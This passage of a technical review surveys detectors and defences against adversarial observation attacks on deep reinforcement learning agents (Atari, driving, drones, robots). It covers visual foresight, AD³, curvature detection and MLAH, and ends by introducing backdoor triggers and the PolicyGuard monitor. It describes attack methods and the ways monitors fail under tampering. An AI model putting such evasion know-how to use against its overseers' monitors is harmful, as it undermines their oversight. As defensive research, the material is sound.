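A supervised classifier like the kicker's is even less suited to detecting observation perturbations than to detecting adversarial policies. Training a new adversarial goalkeeper takes hours, but an attacker who tampers with images can switch methods by running a different program. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues point out in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that detectors trained on perturbed inputs have proved less robust to perturbations that were not in their training data.

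Three detectors for Atari agents avoid this problem by learning only from normal play, which makes them anomaly detectors. *Visual foresight* predicts the next screen and checks whether the agent would act differently on the prediction. The *Action Distribution Divergence Detector* checks whether the agent's actions follow one another in the usual way, without using the screen. A method by Ezgi Korkmaz and Jonah Brown-Cohen measures how the network's loss curves around the current image. Each can in principle catch attacks not yet invented, provided they disturb the quantity it measures.

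### Predicting the next screen

Atari agents typically make 15 decisions a second, and very little changes on the screen between one decision and the next. A program that knows the last few frames and the agent's last few actions can therefore draw the next frame quite accurately. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, use such a program to check the frame that actually arrives. At every time step $t$, visual foresight works as follows:

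1. A prediction network takes the previous $m$ frames and actions and draws a predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$.
2. The policy processes the observed frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame separately, which gives two distributions over the possible actions.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two distributions:

$$D = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\big|$$

4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $H$, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

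The sum $D$ is called the L1 distance. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no action in common. Suppose that a Pong agent has three actions and the threshold is 0.5 (all the numbers here are invented):

| Frame given to the policy | Up | Stay | Down | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted frame | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Observed frame, no attack | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
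| Observed frame, attack that changes the preferred action | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Observed frame, attack that does not | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Without an attack, the distance is $0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.08$, so the agent acts normally. In the third row it is $0.70 + 0.05 + 0.65 = 1.40$, so the detector raises an alarm. The agent then uses the weights in the first row and most likely moves up, as it would have without the attack. The attack in the last row also raises an alarm, although the agent would probably have moved up anyway.

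Comparing actions is more useful here than comparing pixels. A predicted frame always contains small drawing errors, which could easily be larger than the perturbation. Most of those errors don't affect the policy's choice of action, but the attacker selects the perturbation because it does affect that choice.

### How well visual foresight detects attacks

Lin and colleagues trained agents to play Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man using deep Q-learning (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each available action. For each game, they recorded a million frames of play to train the prediction network. They made the agent act at random 30% of the time, presumably so that the recordings would include unusual situations.

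The attacker in their tests knew the policy's weights but did not know about the detector. It used three methods. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used, and the *basic iterative method* repeats it in smaller steps. The *Carlini–Wagner* method searches for the smallest change that achieves the attacker's aim. No pixel could change by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one 8-bit brightness level.

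The researchers compared visual foresight with three single-frame detectors designed for image classifiers. *Feature squeezing* smooths the image and checks whether the network's output changes. An *autoencoder* learns to reproduce normal frames. The one used here had the same design and training data as the prediction network but did not receive the agent's actions. *Dropout-based detection* runs the policy 30 times with random units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of attack. The comparison is fair because none of the three needs examples of attacks.

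Each time step had a 50% chance of being attacked. The results are curves of *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, against *recall*, the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Visual foresight compared favourably with the other detectors in all five games. Lin and colleagues do not give error rates at a chosen threshold, so it is hard to say how many false alarms a player would face. Precision would be lower if the attacker tampered with only a few steps in each game.

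They counted an attack as something to detect only if it changed the agent's action, reasoning that including failed attacks might make the detector look unreasonably good. But excluding them could also make the detector look too good, because $D$ measures how far the action distribution has moved, and an attack that changes the preferred action will usually move the distribution a long way. In the example above, a threshold of 1.0 would catch the successful attack and miss the failed one.

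The reported recall is therefore the share of *effective* attacks that the detector catches. That is a sensible measure for protecting the agent's next move, since a failed attack does no immediate harm, but it is less suited to judging how reliably the detector would reveal screen tampering. It is also unclear whether an alarm during a failed attack counted as a false alarm.

### Acting on the predicted frame

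Lin and colleagues tested the response by varying the share of attacked steps from none to all, with five trials per game. Agents that switched to the predicted frame kept performing well even when the attacker tampered with a large share of the steps. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give the percentage of the reward the agents kept.

Agents that responded to an alarm with a random action did much worse. An alarm alone is therefore of little use to an Atari player, which has to choose an action 15 times a second. The kicker in Kick and Defend had an easier problem because it could ignore the goalkeeper's position and still see the ball. An Atari agent that discards the screen has no other input, so it needs a substitute.

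The predicted frame is least reliable as a substitute when the alarm is false. A false alarm occurs when the policy reacts differently to the predicted frame and a genuine one, usually because the prediction has a significant error. The agent then replaces an accurate frame with a misleading one. How much harm this does depends mainly on the prediction network.

For Pong, Lin and colleagues saved six versions of the prediction network at different stages of training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and found that more accurate versions made better detectors. They expect visual foresight to suit games, simulations and robots in controlled indoor settings. Street scenes vary too much for anyone to predict the next frame as accurately.

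Another possible weakness is that the prediction network works from earlier frames, which the attacker may also have altered. The researchers attacked 200 frames in a row in three games, and the distance $D$ still tracked the attacked periods well. Their explanation is that the perturbations are designed to fool the policy and so have little effect on a different network with a different task.

### Perturbations prepared in advance

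That explanation did not hold for every attack. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rebuilt visual foresight and tested it in Pong and Freeway against *universal perturbations*, which are fixed patterns that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to whatever is on the screen. Adding the pattern takes about 0.03 milliseconds and a new frame arrives every 17 milliseconds, so the attacker can keep up with the game.

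The agent's input consists of four frames. The UAP-S attack uses a different pattern for each frame, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. OSFW is an older attack that computes a pattern from the opening of each episode and uses it for the rest. OSFW(U) is a version of OSFW with a pattern prepared in advance. A Pong score runs from −21, if the agent loses every point, to +21, if it wins every point. The table gives averages over ten games, and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to a pixel.

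| Attack | No defence, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Visual foresight, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Visual foresight, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | Visual foresight, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

Visual foresight restored a perfect score against FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every input. It gave the agent effectively no protection against OSFW and OSFW(U). In Freeway, visual foresight kept the score at 20.9 against OSFW(U) with the smallest perturbations, but the agent scored zero at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

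Tekgul and Marchal note that the method depends on prediction accuracy and the threshold. Another plausible explanation is that a fixed pattern is easy to predict. It appears in every frame the prediction network receives, so the network may copy it into the predicted frame, and the policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames. Lin and colleagues had considered this possibility but knew of no prediction network that could produce a frame that would fool the policy.

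The rebuilt detector may not match the original exactly. Tekgul and Marchal describe it as comparing the estimated values of two actions, whereas Lin and colleagues compared whole distributions. It also predicts only the newest of the four frames, so the other three could still carry the attacker's pattern.

Even when nobody was attacking, the rebuilt defence lowered the Freeway agent's average score from 34 points to 32, probably because of false alarms.

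More recent attacks are designed to stay consistent with earlier frames. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate realistic false images that fit what the agent has already seen, such as a street scene with a pedestrian missing. These should be harder to detect by predicting the next frame.

### The order of the agent's actions

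Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), records only the agent's actions and does not use images. A Pong paddle that is moving up will usually keep moving up for several steps, and a well-trained agent shows similar patterns from one game to the next. An attack that keeps changing the agent's actions tends to disrupt these patterns.

AD³ describes these habits with a *bigram model*, which gives the probability of each action given the one before it. To estimate the probability that "down" follows "up", it counts how often the agent moved up and what it did next. The detector then compares the probabilities in the current episode, $q$, with those learned from normal play, $p$, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. One standard way of writing this for a bigram model is

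$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a q(a) \sum_{a'} q(a' \mid a) \log \frac{q(a' \mid a)}{p(a' \mid a)}$$

where $a$ is the previous action and $a'$ the current one. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that in normal play the agent follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time and with "down" the other 20%. If an attack makes both equally likely, "up" contributes $0.5 \log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$, weighted by how often the agent moves up.

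The detector needs two sets of normal games before it can start:

1. The agent plays 12 episodes, from which AD³ learns the normal probabilities.
2. The agent plays 24 more episodes. AD³ computes the divergence at every step, leaving out a start-up period, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of these values. In Pong it uses the 100th percentile, which is the largest value that occurred.
3. During deployment, AD³ updates the current episode's probabilities at every step. After the start-up period, it raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for a large enough share of a time window, such as 90%.

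The published wording of the last rule could also mean that the divergence must exceed the threshold by a certain percentage.

The detector needs a start-up period because a handful of actions gives very poor estimates of the probabilities, so the divergence is high at the beginning of every episode. This period also makes the detector slow. In Pong it lasts 400 steps, and the window is 200 steps. At 15 steps per second, the detector cannot raise an alarm in the first 27 seconds of a game and probably takes closer to 40. Visual foresight, in contrast, can respond to the first altered frame.

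### Error rates and short games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ on three games against the same five attacks, using agents trained with three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). Each result comes from ten episodes, with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Game and agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1.0 | 0.8 against FGSM, otherwise 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
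| Freeway, PPO | 1.0 | 0.5 against OSFW, 0.6 against OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.2 against OSFW(U), otherwise 0.7 | 0.2 against OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, A2C | 1.0 | 0.8 against UAP-S, otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, PPO | 0.8 against OSFW, UAP-S and UAP-O; 1.0 against FGSM | 1.0 against these four |

The perfect scores in Pong are impressive, especially since they include the attacks that defeated visual foresight, but ten episodes is a small sample. A detector that misses one attack in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

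The researchers also chose the length of the start-up period, the window and the other settings by searching for the combination that best balanced precision and recall. Examples of attacks therefore influenced the detector's settings, even though its model of the agent's actions came only from normal play. The reported scores seem to come from the best combinations, in which case they are probably somewhat optimistic.

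Most of AD³'s misses in Freeway can be explained by attacks that changed few of the agent's actions, in some cases as few as 20% to 30% in an episode. These attacks left AD³ little to detect, but they also left the agent's score high. This explanation does not cover the DQN agent under FGSM, where recall was 0.8. In the tests of visual foresight, the same attack reduced the undefended agent's average score from 34 points to zero, so an attack that AD³ misses can evidently still ruin the agent's performance.

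Breakout is difficult for AD³ because an agent under attack loses quickly, sometimes within 112 steps. Tekgul and Marchal shortened the start-up period to 60 steps and the window to 40 so that AD³ could raise an alarm before the game ended. But 60 steps are too few for the probabilities to settle, so the divergence is high in normal games too. If the test included as many normal episodes as attacked ones, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means that about four in ten normal games set off a false alarm.

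Wu and colleagues still presented AD³ as a representative detection method in their 2025 survey. A detector that needs a minute of play to recognise an attack may be adequate for long tasks with repetitive actions, but it cannot protect an agent that loses after eight seconds.

### Stopping the game

An alarm from AD³ does not identify the right action, so Tekgul and Marchal suggest that the agent suspend the episode, at least in tasks with a clear bad outcome. In Pong, an undefended agent lost all ten games under each of the five attacks. With AD³, it lost none at $\epsilon = 0.01$ or $0.02$. With visual foresight instead of AD³, it lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U).

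The researchers do not count a suspended game as a loss, so AD³'s perfect result means that it raised an alarm before the end of every attacked game, which the recall figures already imply. An agent that quit every game at the start would also have lost none. The losing rate does not measure whether a suspended game could have been won, and visual foresight, unlike AD³, kept the agent playing. Tekgul and Marchal therefore propose AD³ as a supplement to methods that help the agent keep playing, for cases where those methods fail.

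Stopping makes more sense for a car, and Pintor and colleagues gave a simulated motorway driver an extra "failsafe" action that represents pulling into the emergency lane. The attacker tampered with the car's readings of other vehicles' positions and speeds to make it brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. They tried eleven standard anomaly detectors, which monitored the activations of the driver's policy network and had trained on 500 examples of normal driving. Eight had an AUROC of 1.00 (to two decimal places) against the strongest version of all three attacks.

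They then chose one of these eight and set its threshold so that 10% of normal examples would raise an alarm. The detector prevented the crashes that the attacks had caused without it. As in Pong, though, stopping the run counted as success. With a 10% false alarm rate at every step, the detector would probably also stop most uneventful drives, which last up to 40 steps.

### How the loss curves around an image

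*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a method that detects tampering from the current observation alone. The method makes a small change to the observation and measures how the policy network responds. AD³, by contrast, needs hundreds of actions, and visual foresight needs several earlier frames.

Let $a^*$ be the action that the network prefers for the observation $s_0$. The detector uses the same kind of loss as FGSM, which is low when the network is confident in its choice:

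$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

It computes the gradient of this loss and takes a small step in the direction

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(s_0))}{\lVert \nabla J(s_0) \rVert_2}$$

Apart from its length, this is the same step as in FGSM. The detector is in effect carrying out a tiny attack on its own input. The gradient also gives a straight-line forecast of what the loss should be after the step, and the detector's score is the actual loss minus this forecast:

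$$\mathcal{L} = J(s_0 + \eta) - \big[\, J(s_0) + \nabla J(s_0) \cdot \eta \,\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^\top \nabla^2 J(s_0)\, \eta$$

The expression on the right is the quadratic term in the local approximation of the loss. The matrix $\nabla^2 J$, the Hessian, contains all the second derivatives and describes how the loss curves in every direction. The paper leaves out the factor ½, which makes no difference once the threshold has been set. Computing the whole matrix during play would be infeasible, because an input of four 84 × 84-pixel frames has 28,224 numbers, giving the matrix about 800 million entries. Computing the score takes only one gradient and two runs of the policy network.

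In normal play, $\mathcal{L}$ varied little and was usually negative, meaning the loss rose less than the straight line predicted. $\mathcal{L}$ was clearly higher for tampered images.

The way attackers find their perturbations explains this. They search near one image for a point where the network strongly prefers a wrong action, while trying to stay close to the original. The search minimises a loss, and it would keep going if the loss curved steeply downwards in some direction, so the point where it stops cannot have much downward curvature. Training the agent, by contrast, adjusts the network's weights to work well over a huge number of images, which does not necessarily put any one of them at such a minimum.

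Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen make the part about attackers precise. Suppose that an attacker who wants the action $\tau$ minimises

$$f(s) = J(s, \tau) + d(s)$$

where $J(s, \tau)$ is the loss with $\tau$ as the preferred action and $d(s)$ is a penalty for moving away from the original image. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot curve downwards in any direction. If the penalty's upward curvature is at most $c$, the loss can curve downwards by at most $c$ as well, since otherwise the sum would still curve downwards. In terms of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which gives the strongest downward curvature,

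$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(s^{\text{adv}}, \tau)\big) \ge -c$$

After a successful attack, $\tau$ is the action that the network now prefers, so this is also the loss that the detector measures.

The result limits the downward curvature at tampered images, but does not prove that normal images have more of it, which the detector also needs. It also assumes that the attack ends exactly at a local minimum, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often do not. The evidence for the detector therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

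### Detection with one false alarm per hundred frames

To set the threshold, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen run the agent without attacks and record the mean $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the score. The detector then raises an alarm whenever

$$|\mathcal{L} - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\sigma$$

where a larger $t$ means fewer false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean is −0.05, the standard deviation is 0.01 and $t$ is 3. If the straight line predicts a loss of 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.24, the score is −0.06, only one standard deviation from the mean. If the actual loss is 0.31, the score is +0.01, or six standard deviations away, and the detector raises an alarm.

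They tested the method on seven Atari games against six attacks, with a threshold that produces false alarms on 1% of normal frames. They compared it with a simpler method of their own, which adds random noise to the image and measures how much the loss changes, and with the *odds* method, which Roth and colleagues designed for image classifiers. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the seven games.

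| Attack | Curvature | Random noise | Odds method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% | 26.4–91.1% |
| FGSM with momentum | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic Net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

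The two momentum attacks are refinements of FGSM, and DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest point where the network's decision changes. Carlini–Wagner and Elastic Net explicitly minimise the perturbation and were the hardest to detect, but the curvature method still caught more than two thirds of these attacks in every game. The odds method missed nearly all the Carlini–Wagner attacks. The curvature method was the best of the three detection methods in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack.

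These results are much more informative than precision–recall curves without numbers because they give both kinds of error at the same threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would still receive a false alarm about every seven seconds. The detection rates also fall when the attacker tries to keep $\mathcal{L}$ low during the search.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test any response to an alarm, although their paper's title mentions robust decisions. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the detector would help an agent earn more reward. Since an alarm can come at any frame, a natural response would be to replace that frame with a substitute, such as the one from visual foresight. But the agent would then need a prediction network, and the curvature method would lose one of its main advantages, that it needs almost no preparation.

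Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe their method as the first to detect adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, but Lin and colleagues had done this six years earlier. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not compare their method with visual foresight or AD³, so it is unclear which of the three would detect the most attacks at the same rate of false alarms. The universal perturbations that defeated visual foresight would be a particularly useful test, because an attacker computes each one to work on many images at once, so it need not leave any single image at a local minimum.

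### Newer image detectors

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment with two newer image detectors in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. In most cases, the detectors caught over 70% of simple attacks, but they did much worse against attacks that take earlier perturbations into account when choosing each new one. Good results against FGSM therefore don't reliably predict how well a detector will handle current attacks.

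*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) studies attacks on robots instead of game players. It defends OpenVLA and π₀, two models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The detector compares the camera image with the robot's joint readings and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering with the image. Like visual foresight, it checks the image against other information about the same moment, but that information comes from a separate sensor instead of earlier images.

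The experiments include feature squeezing, which Lin and colleagues also used for comparison, and Deep kNN, which measures how far an input's activations are from those of familiar inputs. Deep kNN had a high AUROC for π₀ when the attacker placed a conspicuous patch in the image, but did much worse for OpenVLA. Detectors that rely only on the image had even more trouble with an attack that adds a natural-looking second robot arm to the scene. The joint readings help here because changes to the image do not affect them, provided that the attacker cannot alter the readings too.

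## A controller that changes policy when it judges itself under attack

An agent that still receives rewards while it operates can use how well its actions turn out as evidence of an attack, which none of the three Atari detectors does. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, used this idea to build a controller called the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH). It has a *normal policy*, a *coping policy* for use under attack, and a supervisor that chooses between them. All three keep learning during attacks. The attacker tampers with the agent's observations only during some periods and cannot change the rewards.

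### Results that keep falling short

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a *value function* $V(s)$ alongside the policy. It estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state $s$ onwards. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. Over a single step it is

$$\zeta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms are the reward received and the value of the agent's new position, and the last is the value the agent had expected. MLAH takes a weighted sum over several steps, $\zeta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\zeta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\zeta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink.

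With an accurate value function, the advantages of a policy's own actions average about zero in normal play, because good and bad luck cancel out. During an attack, the policy acts on false observations and its results keep falling short of the value function's estimates. The supervisor can detect this shortfall without information about the attack's method. Havens and colleagues define an attack as any tampering that lowers the agent's return, so every attack by this definition affects the quantity the supervisor monitors.

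The follow-up study, *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019), includes a grid world simple enough to calculate by hand. The agent moves on a 21 × 21 grid and earns 100 points for reaching the centre. On any other step it loses 1 point, and it also gains 10 if it moves one square closer or loses 10 if it moves one square away. (The published formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) A *mirror attack* replaces the agent's observed position with its reflection about the centre line, so an agent to the left of the goal sees itself on the right and walks the wrong way.

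Without discounting, an agent three squares to the left of the goal expects 9 + 9 + 100 = 118 points. A step to the right earns 9 and leaves 109 to come, so the advantage is 9 + 109 − 118 = 0. Under the mirror attack, the agent steps left and loses 11 points. It now observes itself four squares from the goal, where it expects 127 points, so the advantage is −11 + 127 − 118 = −2. This shortfall comes from two wasted steps and is small compared with 118, but it recurs with every step the agent takes away from the goal. In a task with more randomness, the supervisor would need many steps to distinguish such a small difference from bad luck.

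Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a gap of this kind guarantees detection. Their attacker intercepts the signals between an agent and a machine, and sends the agent invented states based on its own model of the machine. The detector averages the gap separately for each combination of state and action, and raises an alarm if any average is too large. In the long run, it can guarantee detection without false alarms exactly when

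$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's value estimates, and $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest change in expected value, over all state-action pairs, caused by errors in the attacker's model. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the estimates are accurate to within 1 point, the change must exceed 3.98 points for every pair. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a trustworthy error bound is hard to get for a deep network.

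An attacker with a perfect model causes no change, because in this setting the rewards follow from the invented states. MLAH's rewards are genuine, so to hide the gap between expected and actual rewards, an attacker would have to show the agent states in which it expects rewards as bad as those it receives. Havens and colleagues consider this especially hard or infeasible, though they did not test it.

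### One cycle of detection, switching and learning

The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. The supervisor receives two numbers, the recent advantage according to the normal policy's value function and the recent advantage according to the coping policy's.
2. It decides whether to keep the current policy or switch to the other.
3. The chosen policy receives the observation, which may be false, and acts.
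4. After a batch of steps, each policy learns from the steps it controlled, and the supervisor learns from all of them.

The supervisor is a neural network that learns from the same rewards as the policies, so nobody has to label steps as attacked or normal. The designers can train the normal policy beforehand without attacks. The coping policy usually starts from random behaviour, since the designers do not know what attack to prepare it for.

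When an attack begins, the normal policy's advantages turn negative, which favours trying the coping policy, although it is no better at first. The coping policy then trains on the steps it controls during the attack. As it improves, its value function becomes more accurate, which helps the supervisor choose between the policies. The process can go wrong at this stage, because poor choices by the supervisor mix attacked and normal data, and badly trained policies produce noisy advantages.

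A single policy would face a contradiction in the grid world, where the same observation calls for a step left during a mirror attack and a step right otherwise. Havens and colleagues analyse the effect on the value function. Let $m$ be the probability that a normal step is followed by another normal one, and $n$ the probability that an attacked step is followed by a normal one. If $V_0$ is the expected return in normal conditions and $V_1$ the return under constant attack, a single policy underestimates $V_0$ by

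$$\frac{1-m}{1-m+n}\,(V_0 - V_1)$$

With separate policies, the normal policy's error is $(1-m)(V_0 - V_1)$. For $m = 0.995$ and $n = 0.005$, the error falls from 50% of $V_0 - V_1$ to 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the agent always correctly detects whether it is under attack.

### Returns with a perfect supervisor

The main numerical comparison relies on the same assumption. Havens and colleagues first replaced the supervisor with an "oracle", which is told when each attack starts and stops, and compared this agent with a single policy trained with the same algorithm, PPO. The table shows average returns, scaled so that 1 is the best. The attack lengths follow from the values of $m$ and $n$, assuming that conditions can change at every time step.

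| Average attack length | Single policy, in training | Two policies, in training | Single policy, tested without attacks | Two policies, tested without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 steps | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

In all four rows with attacks, the agent is under attack half the time, so only the length of the attacks varies. During training, separate policies helped most when the attacks were long and made almost no difference when conditions changed every couple of steps.

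The scores near 1 come from test runs without attacks, and show that the normal policy stays intact when another policy handles the attacks. The evidence that the coping policy works under attack is weaker. In Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot must hop forward, Havens and colleagues found that the single policy did better than the pair of policies during attacks, though much worse in normal play. The attacks were also crude, mostly random noise or a roughly constant shift added to the observations, rather than perturbations computed to fool the policy.

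### The learned supervisor

Two experiments tested a supervisor that had to detect attacks on the agent by itself. One used an inverted pendulum, a pole the agent balances on a cart, with 5,000 attacked steps followed by 10,000 normal ones. The supervisor started with two random policies and learned to use one during attacks and the other during normal periods, "with few exceptions" according to Havens and colleagues.

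The other experiment used an 11 × 11 grid with a mirror attack. The normal policy trained for about 40,000 steps, after which attacks started or stopped every 5,000 steps. MLAH took about 50,000 more steps to learn when to switch policies and how to move under attack, or about five attacks if attacked and normal periods alternated evenly.

Havens and colleagues do not report the supervisor's rates of false alarms and misses, or its detection delay. In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), one referee asked for a plot of the learned supervisor's returns against the oracle's, which would at least have shown how much its mistakes lowered the returns. The main text of the published paper has no such plot. The same referee pointed out that the agent must receive an unexpectedly low reward before it can detect anything, which is a particular problem when rewards are rare. The kicker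 in Kick and Defend, for example, receives its main reward when the episode is already over.

### When attacks come in short bursts

To study MLAH more closely, Lee and colleagues trained its normal policy for 40 rounds on the larger grid, then the whole system for another 450 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, with attacks at intervals of 10,000 steps. A single policy lost reward in every attack. MLAH's reward mostly stayed at the normal level, and under the mirror attack its coping policy learned to do the opposite of what the false position suggested. Sometimes the supervisor became unstable and rewards fell during attacks again, but the supervisor recovered after enough bad results.

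The researchers then shortened the interval in stages from 10,000 steps to 2. With long intervals, the median reward was above 150, with occasional collapses when the supervisor chose badly. Below 250 steps, the collapses became rarer, but typical rewards were lower and more variable. Lee and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could no longer distinguish the two conditions, so both policies learned the same compromise. They add that a few steps in the wrong direction lose few points in the grid world compared with the 100 for reaching the goal.

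They also came closest to measuring the supervisor's errors. In one run, they counted how often it used the "wrong" policy, having designated one policy for normal conditions and the other for attacks. The count was high at first and fell to zero after about 300 rounds, yet rewards stayed close to normal for most of that time because the two policies had adapted to each other's roles. They later swapped back. A supervisor can separate the two conditions well while using the opposite labels, so the count is not an error rate. Swapped labels make no difference to the agent's reward, but they prevent an operator from telling whether the system is under attack by looking at which policy is in control.

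### What a second policy costs

Masking and frame substitution can work the first time an attack occurs, because neither has to be learned under attack. To learn a coping policy, the agent has to experience the attack and perform badly for a while. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a drone may not survive five attacks while it learns. The agent also needs a reward signal after deployment, which many agents don't have.

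If the supervisor switches wrongly in normal conditions, a coping policy that has learned to reverse directions walks away from the goal and loses 11 points per step instead of gaining 9. A false alarm then loses as many points per step as a miss. But the supervisor keeps receiving advantages, so it can switch back. When an attack ends, the coping policy's results start to fall short, as the normal policy's did when the attack began. The kicker's classifier, by contrast, could not change its first classification during an episode.

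### Policies prepared in advance

Later systems avoid learning during the attack by preparing several policies beforehand. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies suited to different attacks, because a single policy built for the worst case tends to perform poorly when attacks are weak or absent. The agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode, favouring those that have earned more reward so far, and never judges whether it is under attack.

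This approach comes with a guarantee. If an episode has $H$ steps with at most 1 point each, then after $T$ episodes with $K$ policies, the average shortfall compared with the best policy in the set is expected to be at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}}$$

With four policies, it takes about 2,200 episodes to guarantee a shortfall below 10% of the maximum return. The agent may adapt much faster in practice, but it cannot change policy during an episode.

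*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies a similar idea to drones that have to avoid moving obstacles. The system chooses among a standard policy and four others trained with an adversary that controlled 10% to 40% of each action. It prefers policies whose value estimates shift little under attack, and gives recent results more weight than old ones. In simulated flights under a gradient-based attack, it earned about 50% more reward on average than the comparison methods. Safety improved less, with about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and 10% more than another robust method. The simulation produces each false observation from a true one, so the switching rule can compare the two. An attacked sensor on a real drone would supply only the false observation, so it is unclear what the rule would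 compare it with.

Control engineers have long used a simpler fallback, the *Simplex architecture*. A high-performance controller runs as long as a monitor classifies the system as safe. Otherwise, the monitor switches to a simple controller, which might just bring the machine to a halt. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this design to systems with deep-learning components, and notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also switch back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. The simple controller doesn't have to be trained under attack, which avoids MLAH's largest drawback, but it usually performs worse than a policy that has learned to counter the attack.

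These monitors respond to danger, whatever its cause, and do not try to recognise an attack. Perturbed observations can defeat them if they rely on the same measurements as the agent. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that existing guarantees for such architectures assume the monitor's errors are either zero or random, which is not true of errors caused by an attacker. A monitor that receives a false position may judge a dangerous state to be safe and never hand over control. MLAH is less exposed to this problem, but only if the attacker cannot alter the channel that carries its rewards.

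## A monitor that flags the steps at which a backdoor takes over

MLAH, the Atari detectors and the kicker's classifier all protect a sound policy from something outside it, but in a backdoored agent the harmful behaviour is part of the policy itself. The agent may observe the world accurately and still start choosing actions that make it lose. Guo and Huang built PolicyGuard to recognise the time steps at which this happens. It flags most of them, but it also flags about one normal step in ten. They did not test how blocking the flagged actions affects the agent.

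### Two kinds of trigger

The attacker can put the trigger directly into the observation:

$$s_{\text{trg}} = m \odot s + (1-m) \odot \Delta$$

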